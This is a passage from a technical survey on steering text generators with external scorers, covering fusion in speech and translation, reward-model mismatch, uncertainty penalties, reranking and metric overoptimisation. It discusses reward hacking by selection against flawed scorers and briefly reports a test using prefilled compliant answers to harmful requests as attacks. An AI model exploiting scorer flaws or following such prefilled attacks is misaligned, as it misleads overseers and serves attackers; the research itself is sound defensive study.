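$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \omega_i\, s_i(x, y)\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is a log-probability or a reward and $\omega_i$ is its weight. The generator has a weight too. When a program searches for the single best output, only the ratios between weights matter, so one of them can stay fixed at 1. When it samples, their overall size matters as well, because larger weights concentrate the probability on fewer outputs. Opinion pools traditionally have non-negative weights that add up to 1, but here they can take any value, including negative ones.

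For calibration, the generator first writes a set of candidate answers to each of 200 questions. Every model in the pool scores every candidate, and each candidate is marked right or wrong against an answer key. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the average probability of picking a correct candidate. Like minimum error rate training, this method uses fixed lists of candidates, but the pool picks candidates at random in proportion to their probabilities. A small change in a weight therefore changes the expected accuracy only slightly, so the program can follow the gradient instead of searching over a function that changes in jumps.

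Their first experiment paired a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images with an artificial reward that was right a chosen percentage of the time. When the reward was very accurate, calibration gave it almost all the weight, and when it was only moderately accurate, the generator got more. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate for guessing, its best weight was negative, because a reward that usually picks wrong answers helps to rule them out.

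The second experiment pooled four small language models on school maths problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and all four scored them. The accuracy on 1,119 held-out problems, in percent, was:

| Model that wrote the answers | Alone | All weights equal to 1 | Calibrated weights, top-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 55.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
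| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 71.6 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

Calibration helped the three weaker generators by 5 to 10 points over equal weights, but made no difference for the strongest one. The learned weights also depended heavily on the generator, so, as in Meng and colleagues' speech experiments, no scorer had a single correct weight. The weight on Phi's score was 35.0 when Qwen2 wrote the answers and 8.8 when Phi wrote them. The weights on Gemma's score were −9.4 and 4.7 in the same two cases.

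A simplified model in the same paper shows why. If the scorers' log-odds for the correct answer follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. They depend on how reliable each scorer is and how strongly its errors correlate with the others'. For two scorers with equal variance, means of 1 and 0.3, and a correlation of 0.6, the weights are in the ratio 0.82 to −0.30. The weaker scorer gets a negative weight, even though it favours the right answer on average, because subtracting its score cancels some of the errors it shares with the stronger one. Prior subtraction in speech recognition also gives a language model a negative weight for what it has in common with another language model.

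Adding more scorers has a limited benefit under the same formula. If they are all equally good and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, any number of them will help less than two independent ones would. Reward models trained on similar human judgements may well be that closely correlated. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino did not test a pool of learned reward models, so we don't know how well calibration would work with one.

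### Without correct transcripts

All of these tuning methods need something to tune against. A correct transcript is ideal because, once someone has typed it, a program can test any number of weights against it with almost no extra effort. For human preferences, developers have to use substitutes, each of which has a weakness.

The reward model used for steering is the least suitable for choosing the weight, since its score rises during overoptimisation. A second reward model is more independent, but reward models often disagree. Wang, Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write ten responses to each of 300 prompts and ranked them with three public reward models. One of these, UltraRM, disagreed with the other two on 31% and 40% of response pairs. Its top-ranked response matched theirs for only 36% and 20% of the prompts, where random choice would give 10%. A weight that is good according to one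 of these models could easily be bad according to another.

A language model can act as the judge, as it did when Wang, Lin and colleagues detected the overoptimisation in ARGS. For their main comparisons, they raised the ordinary method's weight until just before it started to do harm, then used that weight for all the methods. But every new weight produces new responses for the judge to compare. With 300 comparisons, it can distinguish a win-or-tie rate of 40% from one of 55%, but not 52% from 55%, so it can help avoid a disastrous weight but not find the best one. The judge may also share the reward model's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

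Questions with known answers are as reusable as transcripts, and 200 of them were enough for Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino's pool. But developers usually want to steer towards qualities that have no answer key. The best weight for one transducer differed sixfold between kinds of speech, so a weight tuned on maths problems may be wrong for advice or conversation.

People could also rate responses directly. This would be practical for rescoring with the fixed lists of candidates used in minimum error rate training. If people rated ten responses to each of 200 prompts, those 2,000 ratings would be enough to evaluate any weight, because changing the weight only changes which response the program picks. Token-level steering would need new ratings for each weight, since changing the weight changes the text itself.

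A developer could still use questions with known answers to set an upper limit on the weight. Following Ma and colleagues, they could choose the weight with the best ratings among those that reduce accuracy on a set of ordinary questions by no more than, say, 3%. This would catch steering that damages the model's knowledge or reasoning, but it would miss correct answers that are padded or flattering if the reward model overrates them.

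## When the scorer was trained on different data

Plain text is easy to collect, but it is not always the kind of text a system has to produce. In their 2015 translation experiments, Gulcehre and colleagues trained language models on English newswire and added them to translators for four language pairs. The Chinese translator handled text messages and telephone conversations, the Turkish one subtitles of TED talks, and the German and Czech ones news. The results with shallow fusion, in BLEU, were:

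| Translation into English | Sentence pairs for training | Perplexity of the language model | Translator alone | Shallow fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, text messages | 436,000 | 223.7 | 17.36 | 16.42 |
| Chinese, telephone speech | 436,000 | 223.7 | 23.59 | 22.83 |
| Turkish, 2014 talks | 160,000 | 163.7 | 18.64 | 18.66 |
| German | 4.1 million | 78.2 | 23.61 | 23.69 |
| Czech | 12.1 million | 78.2 | 21.89 | 22.18 |

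The news model was worst at predicting the English in the Chinese task, where it hurt translation. It made almost no difference for Turkish, where the change was also below 0.1 on three other test sets, and it helped slightly with German and Czech. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends heavily on how similar the language model's training text is to the text the translator must produce.

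For Chinese, shallow fusion also lowered the scores on the development data used to choose the fusion weight, from 17.32 to 16.59 for messages and from 23.40 to 22.70 for telephone speech. This is odd because the weight was chosen from a range of 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.001, this language model changes the score of an average word by only about 0.005, so even a useless model should hardly change the translations. Either the search missed the smallest weights, or something else in the setup contributed to the loss.

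### Deep fusion and its gate

Deep fusion, the second method in the 2015 study, combines the two networks before either has made a prediction. Each network has a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that summarises what it has processed so far. Deep fusion works as follows:

1. The engineers train the translator and the language model separately, as for shallow fusion.
2. At each step, the program multiplies the language model's hidden state by a number between 0 and 1, called the *gate*.
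3. It joins the result to the translator's hidden state, and an output layer computes the probability of each next word from both.
4. The engineers train only the output layer and the gate on sentence pairs. Everything else stays frozen, so that this training does not overwrite what the language model learned from plain text.

The gate is

$$g_j = \sigma\big(v \cdot s_j^{\mathrm{LM}} + b\big),$$

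where $s_j^{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the language model's hidden state, $v$ and $b$ are learned, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gulcehre and colleagues wanted the influence of the language model to vary from word to word. Chinese has no words for "the" and "a", for example, so an English language model could be a better guide to articles than the source sentence is. For a noun, it might push the translator towards the wrong word.

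Deep fusion did better than shallow fusion on all four language pairs:

| | Change from translator alone (BLEU) | Average gate | Standard deviation of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, text messages | +0.28 | 0.23 | 0.0009 |
| Chinese, telephone speech | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.0009 |
| Turkish, 2014 talks | +1.92 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| German | +0.39 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Czech | +0.47 | 0.31 | 0.008 |

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this advantage to the gate. They note that it was most open for German and Czech, where the language model fitted best. They conclude that deep fusion handles domain mismatch better because it can limit the language model's influence.

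Their figures do not support this well. The gate was least open for Turkish, where deep fusion gained the most. It was only half as open there as for Chinese, although the language model fitted the Turkish task better. The gate also hardly varied within a task. They started it at about 0.26, and for Chinese it ended at 0.23 with a standard deviation of less than 0.001. A gate that opened for articles and closed for nouns would have varied far more, so in practice this one was close to a fixed multiplier.

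The size of the gate is a poor measure of the language model's influence, because the output layer then applies its own weights. Halving the gate and doubling the output layer's weights on the language model would leave the translations unchanged.

The amount of paired data may explain more. The Turkish translator had the fewest sentence pairs, so it had the most to gain from another source of English. The Chinese translator also had few pairs but gained little, which suggests that scarce pairs and a reasonable match in training data both matter. Training the output layer may have helped too. Shallow fusion only adds the two models' predictions, but a trained layer can pick out useful parts of the language model's hidden state even when its predictions are poor. The published results don't include a translator given the same extra training without a language model, so they can't separate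 these effects.

### Three kinds of mismatch

"Domain mismatch" covers several problems that need different remedies:

- *Scorer and task.* The external scorer learned from text unlike the text the system should produce, as with newswire and chat messages.
- *Generator and task.* The generator learned from different data, like the recogniser that McDermott and colleagues trained on YouTube and used for search queries.
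- *Scorer and output.* The scorer has to judge text unlike its training data because of the way this particular generator writes, including the mistakes it makes.

Confusing the first two can make results worse. Suppose again that a caller to a restaurant says "lunch" on a noisy line, and the sound fits "launch" equally well. In one system, the recogniser learned from restaurant calls and the language model from articles about spaceflight. In the other, it is the reverse. The scores for "launch" and "lunch" are:

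| | Restaurant recogniser, spaceflight language model | Spaceflight recogniser, restaurant language model |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Shallow fusion with λ = 1 | 0.24 and 0.14 | 0.24 and 0.14 |
| With prior subtraction | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| With a restaurant language model instead | 0.09 and 0.49 | No change |

Shallow fusion makes the same error with the same scores whether the recogniser or the language model is mismatched. Prior subtraction corrects the error if the recogniser is mismatched, but if the language model is, subtraction removes the only correct expectations in the system and makes the error worse. Closing a gate on the language model leaves only the recogniser's scores, so it helps in the second case and hurts in the first. An engineer therefore has to know which model is mismatched, and can't tell from the combined score.

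If text from the target domain exists, a language model trained on it solves the scorer's problem directly. A gate is useful when the domain changes during use. Ma and colleagues' adaptive method is effectively such a gate, because it switches off the external model where that model is likely to do harm.

None of these remedies targets a mismatch between the scorer's training data and the generator's output. On a bad line, a recogniser might produce "lunch lunch lunch". A language model trained on edited restaurant reviews has the right domain, but its training data contains almost no text like this, so its score for a fourth "lunch" may be unreliable. ARGS has the same problem when it scores unfinished responses. The direct remedy is to train the scorer on the kind of text it will score, as Rashid and colleagues did.

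### Vocabularies and sentence endings

The two models can also split text into different tokens, but shallow fusion requires both to use the same ones. *Dynamic Fusion* (2019) avoids this requirement by using the language model's predictions as an input to the translator. For each word in the language model's vocabulary, the program multiplies the word's vector by its probability according to the language model and by an attention weight computed from the translator's state. It adds up the results and passes the total to the translator's output layer, which produces tokens from the translator's own vocabulary.

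In English-to-Japanese translation of scientific abstracts, a translator that used pieces of words scored 32.35 BLEU on its own. Dynamic fusion raised this to 33.22 with a language model that also used pieces of words, and to 33.05 with one that used whole words. From Japanese to English, the score rose from 22.64 to 23.41 with the first kind of language model and to 22.97 with the second. Using different units therefore reduced the gain but didn't eliminate it. Dynamic fusion requires training the translator with the language model in place, so engineers can't swap in another language model later without retraining the translator.

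Special symbols cause trouble even when the ordinary words match. Most systems have a token for the end of a sentence, and older ones have another for any word outside the vocabulary. News sentences are long, so a news model gives a low probability to stopping after "ok, see you", where a text message may well stop. Gulcehre and colleagues found it important to leave both symbols out of the language model's score. They rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one:

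$$Q'(k) = \frac{Q(k)}{1 - Q(\text{end}) - Q(\text{unknown})}.$$

Suppose the news model gives 0.01 to the end of the sentence, 0.09 to an unknown word and 0.09 to "tomorrow". After rescaling, "tomorrow" has a probability of 0.1, and only the translator scores the decision to stop.

The language model's penalty still applies to ordinary words but no longer to the two special symbols, so the search favours short translations and unknown words unless a length bonus offsets this bias.

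Reward models face the vocabulary problem only in some uses. A reward model that ranks complete responses can divide the text into its own tokens, but one built like a language model, as in GenARM, has to give a probability to each of the generator's tokens. The problem also arises in training. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) say that training a generator with a reward model that has a different tokeniser is complicated, and they tested only reward models with the same tokeniser as the generator.

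### Reward models in new subjects and languages

A reward model is trained on a set of prompts and responses judged by a particular group of people. A developer who downloads it to steer a generator will usually be working with different prompts, responses or people.

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models transfer between datasets meant to capture the same quality. For each of three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets, they trained a small model on the original preference labels, used it to label new pairs, and trained a larger model on those pairs. A Qwen model trained on one harmlessness dataset was 1.48 percentage points more accurate than its small teacher on that dataset, but only 0.52 points more on another. Other combinations were less accurate than their teachers when the dataset changed.

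They suggest that training on one dataset shifts the model's internal representations towards features specific to that dataset. To counter this, they add a penalty for moving the representations away from those of the original language model. Training with this penalty gave the best result, or tied for best, in 41 of 60 comparisons. However, a Qwen model trained this way on one helpfulness dataset still scored 2.61 points below its teacher on another. Labels from a small model may hurt transfer more than human labels would, so these results are only indirect evidence about ordinary reward models.

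*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a larger drop, though its size varied widely between scorer designs. It tests models that check whether a program has translated ordinary language correctly into formal logic. The measure is the chance that a correct translation gets a higher score than an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5. A reward model trained on final outcomes scored 0.762 on familiar material but only 0.509 to 0.577 on six unfamiliar logic datasets. A reward model trained to judge individual steps fell from 0.756 to below 0.6 on two of those datasets but improved slightly on three. The paper's own verifier, which judges through a language model's ordinary text predictions, scored 0.961 on familiar material and at least 0.83 on five of the six new datasets.

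#### The same answer in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight evaluators (four reward models and four general language models acting as judges) on professional translations of the same prompts and responses into 23 languages. The evaluators gave higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web pages was −0.81.

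The usual test of a reward model misses this bias because it only checks whether the better of two responses in the same language gets the higher score. The evaluators were often more than 90% accurate on that test. But when Zhou, Resck and colleagues accepted every response above a single threshold, acceptance rates for the same content differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. In one example, a bad response to a question about free speech scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

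How much this matters for steering depends on the method. A bonus for Hindi cancels out if every candidate is in Hindi, but if some are in another language, steering could reward switching languages. The bonus also matters for methods that use the absolute size of the reward, such as the caps that Wang, Lin and colleagues tested, because a cap chosen for English could make the reward useless in Hindi.

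Training on more languages improves a reward model's accuracy at choosing between two responses. *mR3* (2025) reports that such training narrowed the gap between English and other languages, and its best model averaged 85.04% accuracy. *CroCo* (2026) finds that newer reward models beat earlier ones on a benchmark in 23 languages. Both results measure only this choice, so they don't show whether scores are comparable across languages.

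### Outputs from a different generator

A scorer with good knowledge of a subject can still misjudge the output of an unfamiliar generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each check the answers of all 15. Stronger generators' wrong answers were substantially harder to detect, while their correct answers were only slightly easier to recognise.

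A scorer helps less as the generator improves. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of two Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%, because the smaller model's errors were easier to remove. With the strongest generators, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a checker than a 7-billion-parameter model. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old reward model should therefore expect the reward model to help less, even if the prompts stay the same.

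In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution. They used several to guide Llama and Qwen models on competition maths. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, searches guided by two families of reward models improved steadily with more computation. Searches guided by two other families did worse than taking the most common answer among many samples, which requires no reward model. One of the weaker reward models tended to give short responses high scores, and it had been trained on shorter responses than a related model without this tendency.

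The weaker reward models did better when they ranked complete solutions than when they selected each step. Liu, Gao and colleagues explain that selecting steps with a poorly matched scorer can trap the search in a bad line of reasoning. An error in the reward affects only the final choice in rescoring, but in step-by-step steering it also changes the text that the generator writes next, which may be even less familiar to the scorer.

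Learned estimates of future reward add another source of error. Wang, Lin and colleagues could not get ordinary controlled decoding to work with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Performance fell with one reward model and barely improved with another, and doubling the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 prompts and responses did not help. They blame the prefix scorer, which failed to predict the reward of finished responses. ARGS avoided this particular problem by applying the reward model directly.

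A scorer can still work when the generator changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge whose scores are meant to be probabilities that an answer is right. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on these scores through reinforcement learning, and its answers changed along the way. Across 25,600 answers, the judge's probabilities were off by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average reward never rose above the generator's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. The more accurate reward only partly led to a better generator. The questions had an answer key, so the result may not extend to qualities like helpfulness.

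### What a benchmark score predicts

Developers usually choose a reward model from a ranking, so it matters whether the ranking predicts results with their own generator. In October 2024, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results when those models were used for training.

RewardBench 2 followed in June 2025 with harder and mostly new prompts. In most of its 1,865 tasks, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the first version. To see what the scores predict, Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests, and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The reward models' average benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average accuracy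 of the responses they chose.

Benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to results in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results if they came from the same family as the generator and had suitable training prompts. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had a different starting model or its training prompts differed from the generator's. Some reward models with top benchmark scores did not improve the generator at all.

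They did not test token-level steering, which lies between these two uses. When a reward model ranks 16 ordinary responses, all of them are typical of the generator. Training moves the generator towards text it would rarely have written, where a mismatched reward model is more likely to be wrong. Token-level steering can also push the text away from what is typical, especially at high reward weights, so the correlation of 0.87 is probably too optimistic for steering.

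Even for rescoring, the result comes from one generator. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that an image-caption reward model with higher accuracy on preference pairs did not necessarily choose better captions. Training the model on checked outputs from the generator improved its choices but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper recommends testing a reward model on samples from the generator it will be used with.

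*FLEET* (2026) ran such a test on programming problems. A perfect judge choosing from the generator's candidates would have reached 69% accuracy, but the reward model reached only 25%.

### Gates and uncertainty penalties

The gate in deep fusion hardly changed its output, but the idea behind it has been used again in reward guidance. Lin and Zhang steer only where the generator is uncertain. Their program measures the entropy, or average uncertainty, of the next-token probabilities. When the entropy is above a threshold, the program uses the reward model's gradient to pick a token that should raise the reward, inserts it, and lets the generator continue to the next uncertain point. It tries each segment a few times and keeps the version with the highest reward.

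They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using harmful requests in which an attacker had already written the beginning of a compliant answer. The unsteered model complied with 54.0% of these requests. ARGS reduced this to 43.1%, selecting the best of 64 responses reduced it to 34.3%, and their method reduced it to 26.2%. On MMLU-Pro questions, their method's accuracy kept rising with more computation. Selecting the best of a growing number of complete responses also kept raising the reward, but accuracy eventually fell.

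The gate may have contributed little to these results. In a test on 100 requests, with a threshold of 0.5, the program inserted 16.2% of the tokens in each response, and attacks succeeded 25% of the time. With a threshold of 1.5, it inserted 9.7%, and attacks succeeded 26% of the time. At a threshold of 2.0, the success rate rose to 38%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 therefore saved computation but didn't make the model safer. The gate is also poorly suited to a mismatched scorer because it measures the generator's uncertainty, not the scorer's. When an unfamiliar prompt makes the generator uncertain, the reward model's scores may be uninformative too.

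#### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how familiar a response is to the scoring system. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses from the generator. On similar responses the small network is accurate, and on unusual ones it makes larger errors. They subtract this error from the reward:

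$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ stands for the reward model's features, $P$ for the small network's prediction of them, and λ for the strength of the penalty. The small network needs prompts and responses for training but no human judgements.

A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the program kept the one with the highest score. The small network had trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has much harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard has reasoning tasks from other fields. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512, in percent:

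| | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets. On the familiar problems, combining the reward and the penalty worked best. On the two unfamiliar sets, the program did better when it ignored the reward and picked the most typical answer, because a penalty of fixed strength only partly offset the harm from the reward model. Similarly, in the restaurant example, the right weight for the spaceflight language model was zero.

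Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one GSM8K example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 answers to a long, incorrect one that did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The small network had been trained on answers that mostly followed the format. Favouring typical answers could also hurt where the best response is unusual, as in creative writing.

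*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several other ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the best one varied from case to case. By design, it measured only the quality of the estimates and did not use them to train a generator. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models often overestimate the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Correcting these estimates lets a program generate more attempts for hard questions and fewer for easy ones. But if the correction doesn't change the order of the scores, a program that picks the highest-scoring response will still pick the same one.

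In the language study, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that evaluators tended to give higher scores to text they were less certain about. An uncertainty penalty could offset some of this bias. The penalty would have to be checked separately in each language, since a network trained mainly on English responses could treat all Hindi text as unfamiliar.

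## Choosing among finished outputs and overfitting to the scorer

Rescoring uses the external scorer only to choose among N complete outputs. This avoids the main difficulty of token-level steering, which is predicting how an unfinished output will end. But rescoring can't select an output the generator didn't produce.

Suppose the speaker says "it's time for lunch" and the recogniser's list contains only "it's time for launch", "its time for launch" and "it's time for a launch". Even a perfect scorer can't do better than one error in four words. The *oracle error* of a list is the error rate that results from always picking the output closest to the correct transcript. No scorer choosing from the same list can have a lower error rate.

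A longer list can lower the oracle error but cannot raise it, and the scorer may still choose badly. The programming test in *FLEET* was an extreme case, with an oracle accuracy of 69% and an actual accuracy of 25%.

Rescoring helps less than using the language model during the search, but the size of the gap varies widely. On clean recordings, Lei and colleagues' language model improved results only about a seventh as much in rescoring as it did during the search. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (Koch, Zeyer and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap. On the harder LibriSpeech test recordings, the recogniser had a word error rate of 5.33% on its own, 4.50% with rescoring and 4.27% with the same language model in the search. Rescoring achieved nearly four-fifths of the improvement, perhaps because the better transcript was more often on the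 list of candidates.

Koch and colleagues also added candidates from a *denoising language model*, which reads a finished transcript and writes a corrected one, so it can supply candidates that the recogniser missed. Rescoring the combined list with this model reduced the error rate to 4.37%.

### Noisy-channel reranking

Some scorers work much better on complete outputs. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) brought back the equation from IBM's early work and combined scores from the translator, a language model and a reverse translator, which estimates the probability of the source sentence given the translation. The reverse translator penalises a fluent translation that leaves out part of the source, because the missing part is hard to predict from the translation.

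For a finished list, the reverse translator runs once per candidate. During the search, it would have to run for every possible next word. Yee and colleagues limited this to the ten likeliest words for each of five partial translations, which still meant 50 runs per step. The BLEU scores for German-to-English news were:

| Scores in the sum | List of 5 | List of 10 | List of 50 | List of 100 | During the search |
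|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator alone | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| With language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 39.8 |
| With reverse translator | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | – |
| With both | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 41.0 |

Rescoring beat step-by-step fusion here, the opposite of the result in speech. Much of its advantage came from longer lists, since the two approaches were about equal with five candidates. The two extra scorers also worked better together. On a list of 50, the language model alone added 1.3 points and the reverse translator alone 1.2, but both together added 3.5.

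Yee and colleagues tested whether training the reverse translator on unfinished translations would make it more useful during search. This helped slightly with short beginnings, but the advantage disappeared after about 15 tokens. On complete sentences, the ordinary version was 5.7 BLEU points better. Rashid and colleagues also train their reward models on partial text, so those models could similarly be worse at judging finished responses.

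The method soon became common in competition entries. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian* describes reranking 15 candidates, which the translator produced with or without shallow fusion. Using several reverse translators instead of one did not help.

### Choosing translations with a learned metric

Translation researchers now often rescore with a neural network, such as COMET, trained to predict human ratings. This is very close to using a reward model. Some of these metrics need only the source and the translation, and choosing the candidate they score highest is called *quality estimation* (QE) reranking. Others compare the translation with a human reference, which doesn't exist for new text.

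*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding gets around this by using the translator's other outputs as references. The program samples a set of translations $C$ and picks the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y'),$$

where $u$ is the metric. A translation wins by agreeing with many others, so a strange one should lose. But the metric decides what counts as agreement.

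#### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this procedure to look for errors that COMET misses. For translation between English and German, they sampled 100 candidates per sentence and used different metrics to select among them. For a sentence about the musician Green leaving a band in 1970, selecting with COMET produced a translation with the year 1980.

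A program then flagged numbers in the chosen translations that didn't match the source, and Amrhein and Sennrich checked them by hand. With BLEU and chrF++, which count shared words or characters, 4.4% and 4.6% of the numbers were wrong. With COMET, 7.2% were wrong using the 2020 version and 16.6% using the 2021 version. The samples were the same for all four metrics, so the extra errors came from the selection, not the translator.

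A second test measured how much COMET penalised particular mistakes. Amrhein and Sennrich took correct translations and added, removed or changed single characters, or replaced whole words. These changes lowered the score by an average of 0.037 when made to numbers, 0.068 when made to names and 0.232 when made to ordinary nouns. A wrong digit can change a sentence's meaning more than a misspelt noun, but it lowered the score far less.

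Retraining COMET only partly solved the problem. Researchers added about 61,000 training examples with corrupted numbers or names and gave them lower ratings. On a measure of matching numbers, where 100 is perfect, German-to-English translations chosen by COMET improved from 90.3 to 92.7. Ordinary beam search, which uses no metric, scored 95.9.

#### Metrics and human raters

Researchers often try to avoid this problem by choosing with one metric and evaluating with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether that works. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, chose among them with many different metrics, and scored every choice with all the metrics. These are some of the averages over 14 language pairs:

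| How the program chose | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, no metric | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

On each metric, the translations chosen with that metric scored best. Choosing with MetricX more than halved the MetricX error and also improved the XCOMET score, which would look like independent confirmation that the translations were better. The chrF score fell by almost seven points, but that alone would not prove they were worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference.

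Professional raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy search, and in four cases it was significantly worse, although other learned metrics had scored those translations as significantly better. In one example, a seller says that an item has not shipped yet. Choosing with either MetricX or XCOMET produced a fluent translation in which the item was out of stock.

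An ensemble of metrics did better. The program ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics, including learned metrics and ones that count shared words, and chose the candidate with the best average rank. Raters found these translations significantly better than those from greedy search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the metrics have different biases, so a translation that scores too high on one will usually rank lower on another. In the seller example, the "out of stock" version scored low on two other metrics.

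Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think translation systems have changed since then. Choosing by metric mainly improved fluency and style, where modern language models have little room to improve, and it often made translations less accurate. Only one person rated each passage, so the differences between individual metrics are less certain than the overall pattern.

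Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, found the same conflict between metrics with a 7-billion-parameter translation model and only 20 candidates. When COMET chose English-to-Chinese translations, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. A COMET gain of that size would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. About a third of the translations caused the disagreement, and on most of the rest COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction. The same problem occurred when language models acted as judges. When one judge chose the translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET and chrF both fell.

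Using a metric to choose training data did less harm. Pombal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 80,000 sentence pairs that a QE metric had selected from 10 million. It scored better on all nine metrics they used than a model trained on a random selection, with BLEU rising from 21.7 to 26.2. The harm may be smaller because a model learns general patterns from its training examples, whereas a program that chooses outputs directly can pick the specific translations whose errors the metric misses.

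In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, competition organisers Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that their automatic ranking may favour systems that rerank their outputs. They say human ratings will decide the official ranking.

#### More candidates, worse translations

Longer lists give a flawed metric more chances to go wrong. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, wanted to make reranking faster. Their program generates eight translations at a time and stops when the best score has almost stopped rising. They compared this with scoring all 512 candidates. The results for QE reranking with the quickest of their three main settings, followed by those for all 512, were:

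| Translator | QE metric that chose | chrF++ | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.807, then 0.822 | 40.7, then 39.6 | −8.10, then −7.91 |
| TranslateGemma | 0.830, then 0.838 | 44.6, then 43.6 | −2.98, then −3.12 |
| Hy-MT2 | 0.829, then 0.837 | 48.8, then 47.7 | −2.03, then −2.37 |

Higher is better in every column. Chen and colleagues present this as a way to save time, but the table also seems to show mild overoptimisation. Scoring more candidates raised the metric used to choose among them and lowered chrF++ by about a point for all three translators. The judge's scores are weaker evidence, because they fell for only two translators, and only the change for Hy-MT2 was too large to count as equivalent under the study's test.

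MBR decoding was more stable, with chrF++ changing by no more than 0.15 points in the same comparison. Averaging over the translator's other outputs probably helps, because a rare translation with an undeservedly high QE score is unlikely to resemble most of the others.

### Best-of-N

In alignment, *best-of-N* means sampling N responses and choosing the one a reward model scores highest. This method uses only the reward to choose, whereas speech recognisers and Yee and colleagues' translation systems also use the generator's score.

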